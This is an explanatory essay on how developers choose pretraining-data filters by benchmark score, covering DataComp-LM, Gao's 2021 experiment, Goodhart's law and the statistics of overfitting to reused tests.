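# Choosing training-data filters by benchmark score, and what it does to the benchmarks

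## Web-text filters, benchmark scores and Goodhart's law

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining corpus, the text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens for one recent model. Nobody can read that much text, so developers use filters, which are rules or models that select which documents from a web crawl enter the corpus.

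Developers usually choose a filter by experiment, because people cannot reliably tell from the text alone which of the many possible filters will produce the best model. They train a small model on the output of each candidate filter, keeping the rest of the training the same, then run all the models on a set of standard tests and adopt the filter whose model scores highest. Researchers call this controlled comparison an ablation, and the tests used to choose the filter form the selection suite. Developers of image-text models choose filters for captioned pictures in much the same way. The method takes little compute compared with a full training run, and it gives developers a number they can use to settle disputes. However, a score can rise for reasons other than the model becoming more capable.

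### From crawl to corpus

The raw material usually comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) names nine open corpora that draw on it and describes them as competing on filtering.

Filtering removes most of a web crawl. *FLUX* (2026) reports the losses for 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl, about 425 billion tokens. Language identification removed 81% of the tokens. A group of simple rules, which discard pages with too few words, for instance, or too many lines ending in an ellipsis, removed another 1.4% of the original total. After all the filters, 8.8% remained, before duplicates were removed. Most of the loss therefore came from filtering by language, which has little to do with a page's quality.

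The remaining text is still more than many developers want, and its value varies widely, so they use a quality classifier, a small model that gives every document a score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe. The developer picks some positive examples, texts that the classifier should treat as good, such as encyclopedia articles or well-written answers to questions. A program turns these texts and a sample of ordinary crawl pages into lists of numbers, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It then scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps the top-scoring documents. The fraction kept is called the keep rate.

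If the classifier does its job perfectly, the score of a document x is

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of x among the positive examples and p_crawl(x) its probability in the crawl. A page three times as probable among the positive examples gets 0.75. Since only the ratio matters, a page can earn a high score by being unusual for the web as well as by being typical of the good texts. This has an odd consequence. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, while the same model often became worse at predicting the positive examples themselves. They conclude that the score is best seen as a means of bringing the data into line with the benchmarks, and that it fails their own test of what a measure of quality should do.

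Other classifiers learn from ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, a large language model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, then scored both versions. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed although their originals had scored 2 or less; the share depended on which of three classifiers did the scoring. The automatic rewriting was no doubt imperfect, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, scores meant to measure educational content evidently depend partly on layout and tone.

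### What a benchmark asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Two of them come up again and again in work on filters.

MMLU tests school and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, describe how students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online, including practice papers for real examinations. Each has four options. An invented item of this kind:

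> Which organ secretes insulin?
> (A) The liver (B) The pancreas (C) The spleen (D) The kidney

The evaluator shows the model the question, often after a few worked examples, and takes the most probable of the four letters, according to the model, as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored about 25%. Filter ablations use small models, so a test on which they all do no better than guessing can't be used to rank the filters.

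HellaSwag gives a signal at smaller sizes. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took short descriptions of events from video captions and from the how-to site WikiHow, and asked which of four endings comes next. One ending is the real one. A language model wrote the other three, and the researchers repeatedly replaced those that a second model found too easy to spot. People get 95.6% right. Again an invented item:

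> A man pours batter into a hot pan. When bubbles appear on top, he
> (A) slides a spatula underneath and turns the pancake over.
> (B) pours the bubbles back into the flour and closes the bag.
> (C) lifts the stove and shakes it until the batter is dry.
> (D) butters the spatula and puts it on a plate to cool.

Developers average over many such tests, and here raw percentages mislead, because a score of 55% is respectable with four options and close to worthless with two. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a public testbed for comparing training sets, therefore use centered accuracy:

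centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Centered accuracy rescales a score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. On a four-option test, where chance is 0.25, a model with 55% correct has a centered accuracy of (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. On a yes-or-no test, the same 55% gives 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative value. The rescaling also enlarges differences. One percentage point becomes 1.33 centered points with four options and 2 with two, so noise in a yes-or-no test affects the average more than you would expect from its raw scores.

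### Two proxies

Choosing a filter by benchmark score involves two proxies that are easy to confuse. The classifier's score is a proxy for a document's quality, and the benchmark average is a proxy for a model's general ability.

Tightening the classifier's threshold optimizes the data for the classifier's score. If a developer trains ten models on data from ten different filters and keeps the top scorer, they are optimizing for the benchmark average, even if none of the filters contains a classifier. Better classifiers would not remove this problem, because developers usually use benchmarks to decide which classifier is better.

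The benchmark average can stop tracking ability, just as the classifier's score can stop tracking quality. HellaSwag exists because this had happened to its predecessor, SWAG. BERT, an early language model, scored 86.7% on SWAG after training on its questions, which looked like near-human common sense. When Zellers and colleagues hid the descriptions and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. Much of the apparent common sense was the ability to tell human-written sentences from machine-written ones.

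### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which in its familiar form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

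Stated that way, Goodhart's law is more of a warning than a theory. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which are somewhat relevant to filters.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and cannot be avoided. Suppose the measure equals the true goal plus random noise, M = G + noise. Choosing the candidate with the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the winner's G is on average half as far above the mean as its M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest is seldom the best. Similarly, the filter with the highest benchmark score probably owes part of its lead to luck.

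In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Benchmark scores may track general ability well for models trained on loosely filtered corpora, but poorly when a very strict filter has removed whole kinds of writing from the training data.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a measure, or on something that feeds into it, and breaks its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of students who take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher drills them in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but one score would then be a weaker predictor of the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a machine-learning example in which good answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.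 A filter that fills the corpus with quiz pages would likewise drill the model in test-taking.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. A publisher who knew which features a filter selects for could write pages to pass it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raise this danger about their Wikipedia-style rewrites. The danger matters less when a developer compares filters in-house on an existing crawl.

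El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount, with frequent huge errors favoring the strong form.

### Gao's 2021 experiment

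An early case of Goodhart's law in web-text filtering involves the classifier's score. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Leo Gao, 2021) tested the assumption that discarding more of a crawl leaves better text. The assumption was natural at the time, as OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% of its Common Crawl data when it built GPT-3.

OpenAI had not released its classifier, so Gao built one of the same type with fastText, a fast, shallow text classifier. Gao trained the classifier to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each document, the filter drew a random number τ from a Pareto distribution and kept the document if τ was larger than 1 minus the classifier's score. Raising a setting called α tended to make τ smaller, so documents tended to need higher scores to be kept, though some low-scoring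 pages got through at every setting. Gao trained models on data filtered at six settings of α, which discarded 41%, 64%, 76%, 83%, 88% and 93% of the documents.

Gao fed more raw crawl into the stricter filters so that every setting produced a 40 GB training set. A shortage of text therefore cannot explain why strict filters fail. The models all had 1.3 billion parameters and identical training settings, and Gao tested them on 13 tasks, including HellaSwag, without worked examples.

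As filtering increased, average accuracy rose and then fell. On several tasks, accuracy stayed near chance or was too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, with the turning point varying by task. On almost every task, the most heavily filtered model was not the best.

Gao suggests that Goodhart's law explains the fall in accuracy. Past a certain strictness, the surviving documents would be those with superficial features that satisfy the classifier, and real quality would suffer. He presents this as a conjecture, but he did test one part of it. If the filter were selecting good writing of every kind, the share of book-like text should grow as the filter tightens, since junk pages look nothing like books. A second classifier showed that the share held steady until about 60% of documents were gone, then dropped sharply. Text resembling biomedical abstracts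 began to disappear even earlier. The strict filters were therefore discarding kinds of writing that were rare in OpenWebText2. This doesn't establish that the loss caused the fall in accuracy. Putting the missing books back and checking whether the scores recover could test that, but Gao reports no such run.

He names the regressional variant, which is the wrong label for a curve that turns down. If the noise is normally distributed, selecting harder on the measure still raises the true value, but by less and less, so accuracy should level off. Accuracy would fall only if large errors were frequent, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form, or if the kind of text that passes the filter changed, which is the extremal variant. The disappearance of books from the filtered text suggests the extremal variant.

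Gao's error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs. He also used only one classifier and warned that others might behave differently. Nait Saada and colleagues found that they do. When they trained models of 350 million parameters on data filtered using several sets of positive examples, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally kept improving as the filter tightened. It dipped only when the positive examples were mathematical web pages and the filter was very strict, probably because the selection had become too specialized. Over-filtering is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always begin at the same level of strictness.

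Gao could see that the classifier's score had failed by comparing it with benchmark accuracy. A developer who chooses filters by benchmark accuracy can no longer use it as an independent check, and needs a held-out task that wasn't used to design or choose the filter.

### Four sources of a higher score

Suppose the model trained on filter A beats the model trained on filter B by two points. The lead can come from four places.

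Filter A's higher benchmark score may reflect a gain in general ability, which is what the developer hopes for. In that case, the filter kept text from which the model learned more facts or better habits of inference, and the gain will also show up on other tests and in ordinary use.

One filter may score higher than another by chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, and a test has a limited number of questions. If the developer trained a second pair of models with new random choices, the other filter might score higher. The more filters a developer compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the best score.

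Filter A's model may also lead because its training data resembles the tests. The filter may have kept more pages with the benchmarks' subjects, phrasing or layout, so the model trained on more four-option questions or how-to prose. Some of that training helps with other tasks and some doesn't, which makes this source of the lead the hardest to judge.

Finally, the training data may contain test items, either exact or reworded, which is called contamination. MMLU's questions came from free web pages, so a crawl may well contain some of them, and a filter that favors exam-like pages could keep them at a higher rate than the rest of the crawl.

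The test-specific gain is the part of a gain that does not carry over to other tests of the same ability. Resemblance between the training data and the test contributes to it, as does contamination. Retraining the models will not reveal it, because the same corpus gives the same advantage each time.

It may not be possible to split the two points into four shares that sum to two, because the categories overlap and their effects depend on one another. For example, a page explaining that the pancreas secretes insulin teaches a generally useful fact, resembles a medical question and nearly gives away its answer. As for the effects, suppose 50 questions of average difficulty from a 1,000-question test have leaked into the corpus. A model that would have answered 40% correctly without the leak can gain at most 30 questions from it, or three percentage points. A model that would have answered 80%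 correctly can gain at most 10 questions, or one point. The leak's effect therefore cannot be calculated without first knowing the model's ability, which is what the test was meant to measure.

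## How DataComp-LM chose its filter

DataComp-LM is the most useful public example of choosing a filter by benchmark score, because Li and colleagues reported scores for the filters they rejected as well as the one they chose. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the chosen classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl.

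### The pool and the recipe

Li and colleagues began with the pages Common Crawl gathered before 2023. They extracted the text again from the raw HTML, which gave them about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They left this pool unfiltered so that other researchers could try their own filters on the same data.

Each participant picks one of five scales and receives a random sample of the pool. They turn the sample into a training set by any method they like, then train a model on it with code and settings that Li and colleagues fixed for that scale. Participants at the same scale therefore train models of the same design, with the same learning rate, on the same number of tokens.

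| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Sample of the pool (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion |

A "1x" run trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best use of a given amount of computing, and a "2x" run trains on twice as many. On a single H100, a standard data-center chip, a run takes about 26 hours at the smallest scale and about 7,300 hours at the largest.

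At every scale the sample is about 57 times as large as the training set, so an entrant can discard 98% of the tokens without repeating any text. As in Gao's experiment, a shortage of text therefore cannot explain a strict filter's failure.

Using the same training recipe for every filter makes the comparison fair, but the result then depends on that recipe. A filter that performs best at 20 tokens per parameter might not do so at 500, where a small filtered corpus would run out and the developer would have to repeat it.

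### Three headline scores

Li and colleagues then evaluate every trained model on the same 53 tasks and report three numbers. The first is plain accuracy on MMLU, with five worked examples before each question. The second, DCLM Core, is the average centered accuracy on 22 of the tasks, and the third, DCLM Extended, is the same average on all 53.

DataComp-LM chose the 22 Core tasks, which include HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, because they give a steady signal even when the models are small. This is a sensible criterion, but it limits DCLM Core to tests that small models can already partly do, and such tests probably reward some abilities more than others. If a filter mainly helped with skills that appear only in larger models, DCLM Core would be unlikely to detect the improvement.

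DataComp-LM reports 416 baseline experiments, which covered many decisions besides the quality filter, including how to extract text from HTML and how to remove duplicates.

### Seven filters at the 1B scale

For the main comparison of filters, Li and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters. The baseline was web text that had gone through rule-based cleaning and the removal of duplicates, but no quality model. (It was a reproduction of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus.) So "unfiltered" here means only that nothing had scored the documents for quality. They then applied seven methods to this text:

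- PageRank, which favors pages that many other pages link to.
- SemDedup, which removes documents whose content is close to that of others, even if the wording differs.
- A linear classifier that works on BGE embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning.
- AskLLM, which prompts a large language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training.
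- Perplexity filtering, which keeps documents that a small language model finds easy to predict.
- Top-k average logits, a variant of this, which measures how confident the small model is that each word lies among a few reasonable choices.
- A fastText classifier, the same shallow type that Gao used.

| Filter | DCLM Core | DCLM Extended |
|---|---|---|
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |
| Top-k average logits | 29.2 | 14.7 |
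| Perplexity filtering | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| AskLLM | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Baseline, no quality model | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Classifier on BGE embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| SemDedup | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| PageRank, top 20% | 26.1 | 12.9 |

(Both columns show centered accuracy multiplied by 100.)

The fastText classifier had the highest score on both averages. It is also one of the least compute-intensive methods on the list, because it only looks up words and adds up weights, whereas AskLLM runs a large model over every document. Three of the seven methods did worse than using no quality filter.

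The fastText classifier led the runner-up by one point on DCLM Core. Top-k average logits came second on DCLM Core, but perplexity filtering came second on DCLM Extended, so a developer without the fastText classifier would have had to decide which average to use. AskLLM scored 1.1 points above the baseline on DCLM Core and 0.3 points below it on DCLM Extended.

### Which texts count as good

For their fastText classifier's positive examples, Li and colleagues tried a mixture of two question-and-answer sources rather than the usual reference works or pages that people had recommended to one another. One source was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses written mostly by language models. The other was high-scoring posts from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half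 of them positive examples and half ordinary pages from the baseline corpus.

DataComp-LM compared this mixture with three more conventional sets of examples at the 7B-1x scale. One combined Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books to approximate the examples used to train GPT-3's filter. DataComp-LM also varied the fraction of documents the filter kept when trained on the best-performing set.

| Positive examples | Keep rate | DCLM Core | MMLU | DCLM Extended |
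|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 + ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3-like mix | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 + ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 + ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

Replacing Wikipedia with the question-and-answer mixture as the source of examples added 5.3 points to DCLM Core. At the 1B scale, going from no quality filter to the best one had added 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the models were different sizes, but it suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the type of classifier.

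Instructions and forum answers may have made better examples than an encyclopedia because pages that explain something in reply to a question are better material to learn from. But most benchmarks also consist of questions with answers, so the mixture might have won by resembling them. Either would raise the DCLM Core score, so the higher score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### The choice depends on the score

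Li and colleagues settled on a keep rate of 10%, which beats 15% by 1.2 points on DCLM Core but trails it by 0.1 on DCLM Extended. Because DCLM Extended averages 53 tasks, a difference of 5.3 centered points on a single task, or about four percentage points of raw accuracy on one four-option test, would produce that 0.1 lead. The lead is too small to justify choosing a filter, but a developer who had looked only at DCLM Extended would have had no reason to prefer the stricter one.

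The disagreement is larger than it looks, because the 22 Core tasks are also part of DCLM Extended. Removing them gives the average for the other 31 tasks. For the winning filter it is

(53 × 21.4 − 22 × 41.0) / 31 ≈ 7.5.

The same sum gives 8.5 for the 15% keep rate, which is one point more, 7.6 for the GPT-3-like mix, and 7.3 for both Wikipedia and OpenWebText2. Rounding in the published averages could change each figure by about 0.1. So on the tasks outside DCLM Core, all four sets of positive examples did about equally well at a 10% keep rate, and the winner's 3.5-point lead over the GPT-3-like mix disappears.

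Nearly all of the evidence for the winning examples came from the 22 Core tasks, but this does not prove that the gain was specific to them. Li and colleagues picked the Core tasks for their steady signal, so the noisier tasks are among the other 31. Centered accuracy on those 31 is only 7 or 8 out of 100, not far above guessing, so a real improvement in ability might not show up there yet.

MMLU scores were not enough to choose the filter either. Random guessing scores 25%, and the six models in the comparison scored between 24.2% and 29.2%. The winning filter also led on MMLU, but ranking by MMLU would have put Wikipedia second and the GPT-3-like mix last of the four, below random guessing.

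Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI ran into the same dependence when choosing data for OLMoE, an open language model. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* looks at two training sets that approximate the DataComp-LM mix and the data for an earlier model, OLMo 1.7. Li and colleagues had compared similar mixes on DCLM Core, and scores on the institute's own suite of nine tasks plus MMLU differed much less between the mixes than DCLM Core scores had. One explanation is that DCLM Core is the better measure, as its designers intended. Another is that the DataComp-LM mix was chosen because it scored well on DCLM Core, so its advantage should be largest there. The analysis cannot show which explanation is right, and the datasets in the two comparisons matched only approximately.

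### How benchmark information reaches the filter

DataComp-LM chose its filter by benchmark score, so the filter is not independent of the tests, even though no step of the procedure shows the classifier a test question. The classifier is trained on OpenHermes 2.5, ELI5 and ordinary web pages, and it scores documents without using any benchmark. Li and colleagues also searched their data for leaked test items, which is a separate question.

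The filter depends partly on the benchmark, because DataComp-LM used benchmark scores to choose it. The experimenters tried four sets of positive examples and kept the set with the highest DCLM Core score. They chose the keep rate the same way. They also compared versions of the classifier that used different features, such as single words with or without pairs of neighboring words. Each decision made the filter depend a little more on what the 22 tasks reward, even though the tests influenced the filter only through the experimenters' choices between candidates.

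Very little information passes this way. Choosing one of four sets of examples conveys at most two bits, choosing one of three keep rates conveys at most 1.6, and even picking the best of all 416 runs would convey only log₂ 416 ≈ 8.7 bits. The answer to one four-option question takes two bits, so a developer could not get the answers to thousands of questions into a corpus this way, and memorized answers are not the main worry here.

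But two bits of information from the benchmarks are enough to choose a genre. Once the experimenters prefer question-and-answer text to encyclopedia text, the classifier applies that preference to billions of documents. This can change the corpus enormously and have a large effect on the model. It doesn't require bad faith, because someone who has never read a HellaSwag question can still tune a filter to HellaSwag by repeatedly keeping whatever raises the score.

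A filter chosen by benchmark score can discard text that doesn't improve performance on those benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on web text and measured how well they predicted the solutions to programming problems. Text chosen by the DataComp-LM classifier gave worse results than text chosen by their own method, which selects for variety instead of quality. They attribute the difference to the classifier keeping too little code-related text. A developer who looked only at a 22-task average would not have noticed this. However, Ma and colleagues are promoting a rival method, and a developer who wants code can add it from elsewhere, as Li and colleagues did for their final model.

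### From small models to large ones

A filter chosen with small models is useful only if it also helps large ones. To test this, Li and colleagues compared how ten methods of building a training set scored at smaller scales and at 7B-1x. The correlation with the 7B-1x scores was 0.838 at 400M-1x, 0.956 at 1B-1x and 0.982 at 3B-1x, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the straight line accounts for, about 70% at the smallest scale and 91% at the 1B scale. An experiment at 1B-1x costs around a fifteenth as much as one at 7B-1x and gives most of the same information about which training sets score well, which helps anyone with a limited budget.

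The correlations between small-model and large-model scores are limited evidence that the winning training set produces a more capable model, because the tests are the same at both sizes. A filter could add three points to DCLM Core purely because its documents are laid out like the test questions. If the familiar layout helps models of every size, the filter will do well at both 400 million and 7 billion parameters, which will raise the correlation just as a consistent improvement in ability would.

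A correlation over ten methods can be high even if the top two or three change places, as long as the good methods still score above the bad ones. The correlation is therefore a less reliable guide for a developer who has already discarded the obvious failures and is choosing between filters a point apart.

The final training run is better evidence of a general gain. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from their filtered corpus with some added mathematics and code, and it scored 64% on MMLU. MMLU was closer to a held-out task than HellaSwag was, because MMLU scores in the runs that compared the positive examples had been too near chance to guide the choice. But MMLU was one of their three headline scores throughout, and it consists of questions and answers, the kind of text their classifier had learned to rate highly.

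### People as judges of quality

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested whether developers could ask people which documents are good instead of relying on benchmarks. Sixteen English-speaking AI graduate students and professors judged about 500 documents, drawn at random from text that had not been quality-filtered. Li and colleagues then compared these judgments with their filters' scores and checked whether the filters whose scores best matched the judgments also produced the best models.

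A filter's agreement with the human judges was a poor guide to its DCLM Core score. Li and colleagues suggest that human intuition may not reliably pick out the documents that are most useful for training a language model. This is plausible, because a person probably prefers a polished essay to a clumsy forum thread, but the thread may state more facts per line, and text doesn't have to be enjoyable to be useful for training.

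The same result may also be because the judges recognized good text well enough and DCLM Core is the poor guide. If the winning filters won partly by selecting text that resembles the tests, people judging quality would have had no reason to agree with them. The study judged the humans by DCLM Core, so it can't show whether DCLM Core is a sound standard. Testing that would require training one model on documents that people prefer and another on documents that the classifier selects, then comparing them on held-out tasks.

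Noise in the judges' labels complicates both explanations. Two judges agreed about a document 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random answers to a yes-or-no question. Suppose that each document has a correct label and each judge finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. Even a perfect filter would therefore disagree with a single judge on almost one document in five, and with only 500 documents it would be hard to rank filters of similar quality. I suspect all three causes contribute, but the appendix doesn't include enough information to estimate how much each one does.

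### DCLM Core as a finish line: nanochat

DCLM Core has since been used outside DataComp-LM. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, runs nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply. Its contributors compete to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in the shortest time on one machine with eight H100 chips. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines success as a DCLM Core score above GPT-2's 0.2565, or 25.65 on the scale used above.

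In March 2026 Karpathy replaced nanochat's training data, FineWeb-Edu, with ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia. He had tried many times before to change the data, using FineWeb, DataComp-LM's corpus and the Olmo models' data, with negative results each time. ClimbMix brought "clear and immediate gains". According to the project page, the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, although the new run also used a smaller model.

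DataComp-LM's corpus failed here on the score that had guided its construction, which is slightly surprising. Karpathy gives no figures for the failed attempts, so the reason is unclear. His models are small and he uses his own training recipe, while the correlations between scales that Li and colleagues found apply only to their fixed recipe.

The switch also made an independent check harder. Contributors to nanochat normally report a second number, the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is less noisy than DCLM Core, and Karpathy uses it as a safeguard. A few days after the switch, a later version of the model cleared the GPT-2 threshold comfortably enough that he could have shortened the training, but he decided not to go much further because the validation loss had almost no margin left. But the validation text comes from the same source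 as the training text, so losses from before and after a change of corpus aren't comparable. Contributors can therefore use both measures to evaluate a new optimizer, but only DCLM Core to evaluate a new corpus.

The score is also unreliable. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix command seven times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. That spread, 1.6 points on the scale used above, is larger than the gap between the two best filters in DataComp-LM's comparison at the 1B scale. The average was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven runs fell below it.

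## Chance and repeated use of the same tests

If Karpathy's seven identical nanochat runs had been seven different filters, a developer would have adopted the one with the highest score and reported that score as evidence that it was the best.

### The best of eight

Suppose a developer compares eight equally good filters, and each resulting model's score is the same true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the eight tends to be too high because the developer picked it for being high. The largest of eight independent, normally distributed draws lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will be about 1.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points too high. The multiplier grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. The textbook *Patterns, predictions,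 and actions* (2021) warns that if you keep choosing the model with the lowest test error, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially".

The 0.5 was an assumption, but Karpathy's seven runs allow a rough estimate. The range of seven normal draws averages 2.70 standard deviations, so the runs' range of 1.6 points puts the standard deviation of a DCLM Core score at about 0.6 points. An estimate from seven runs could easily be off by a third, but this one fits with other evidence. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that repeated runs of a one-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most single tasks, for some training corpora. If 22 four-option tasks each had a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors were independent, their average centered accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2 × 1.33 /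 √22 ≈ 0.57 points.

If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of eight equally good filters would score about 0.85 points above its true level on average. DataComp-LM's main comparison had eight candidates, including the baseline, and the fastText classifier beat the runner-up by 1.0 point. Eight equally good candidates would produce a lead that large only about 4% of the time.

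The candidates were probably not equal, though. Their scores have a variance of 1.84, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 contributes 0.36 of that, or about a fifth. A reasonable correction is to move every score a fifth of the way back towards the average. The fastText score was 2.1 points above the average, so it was probably about 0.4 points too high. With this correction, the chance that fastText is really better than the runner-up is roughly 85%.

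The other gaps in DataComp-LM differ in how easily chance could explain them. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85 points. The 3.5-point gap between the question-and-answer examples and the GPT-3-like mix is about four times that, so chance is a poor explanation unless larger models are much noisier than small ones. The gap between keep rates of 10% and 15% is only 1.2 points, and two equally good settings would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The 0.6 figure comes from another project because Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore run-to-run variation.

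The remedy, which takes extra compute, is to retrain the two leading filters with new random choices and discard the original scores, because luck helped select them. Three new runs of each would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.5, enough to make a one-point gap fairly convincing.

### Seeds and questions

A random seed fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training documents. Retraining with different seeds accounts for the luck of the seed, but not for the luck of which questions are in the test. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on N of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 1.6 points for p = 0.5 and N = 1,000. Part of this error cancels when two models are compared on the same test, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Retraining doesn't remove the rest, because if the 1,000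 questions happen to suit filter A, they will suit it again every time the developer retrains.

Adding questions, by contrast, leaves the seed noise in place. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. They also scored checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a run, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, varied within a range of 1.7 points. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between late checkpoints also varied most between seeds and data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer with only one run can therefore get some idea of how noisy a benchmark is.

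Larger test sets did not always give steadier scores. Scores on a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions were noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than scores on 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

### When later choices depend on earlier scores

So far the filters were fixed before anyone saw a score. In that case there is a standard guarantee. Let k be the number of models and n the number of test questions, and suppose the questions are independent draws from the population that the developer cares about. Then

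P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 questions and eight models, there is a 95% probability that all the scores are within 1.7 points of their true values. With 416 models, the margin grows only to 2.2 points.

Developers rarely work this way. They look at the scores, think of a new filter and test again, so the later filters depend on the test questions and the guarantee no longer holds. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how large the resulting error can be by describing an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The attacker fills in many answer sheets for a yes-or-no test at random, submits them all, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. With 400 sheets and 4,000 questions, the combined sheet should score about 57% on the leaderboard but 50% on fresh questions, because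 it is built from random guesses.

Researchers have proved limits on the damage for several ways of using a test. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began the formal study of the problem, and Blum and Hardt summarize that group's results alongside their own. The table leaves out constant factors.

| How the test is used | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | No model depends on any score |
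| Every score published | can reach √(k / n) | Someone exploits the scores |
| Dwork and colleagues, limited rounds | √(r log k / n) | New choices depend on old scores in at most r rounds |
| Dwork and colleagues, general | k^(1/5) (log k)^(3/5) / n^(2/5) | Scores pass through a protective algorithm |
| Blum and Hardt's Ladder | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) | Only clear improvements get a new score |

All of them assume that the questions are independent draws from the right population. Dwork and colleagues rely on differential privacy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that this keeps the answers an analyst receives from depending much on any single data point. The analyst then can't fit a model to individual test items, because the answers reveal too little about them.

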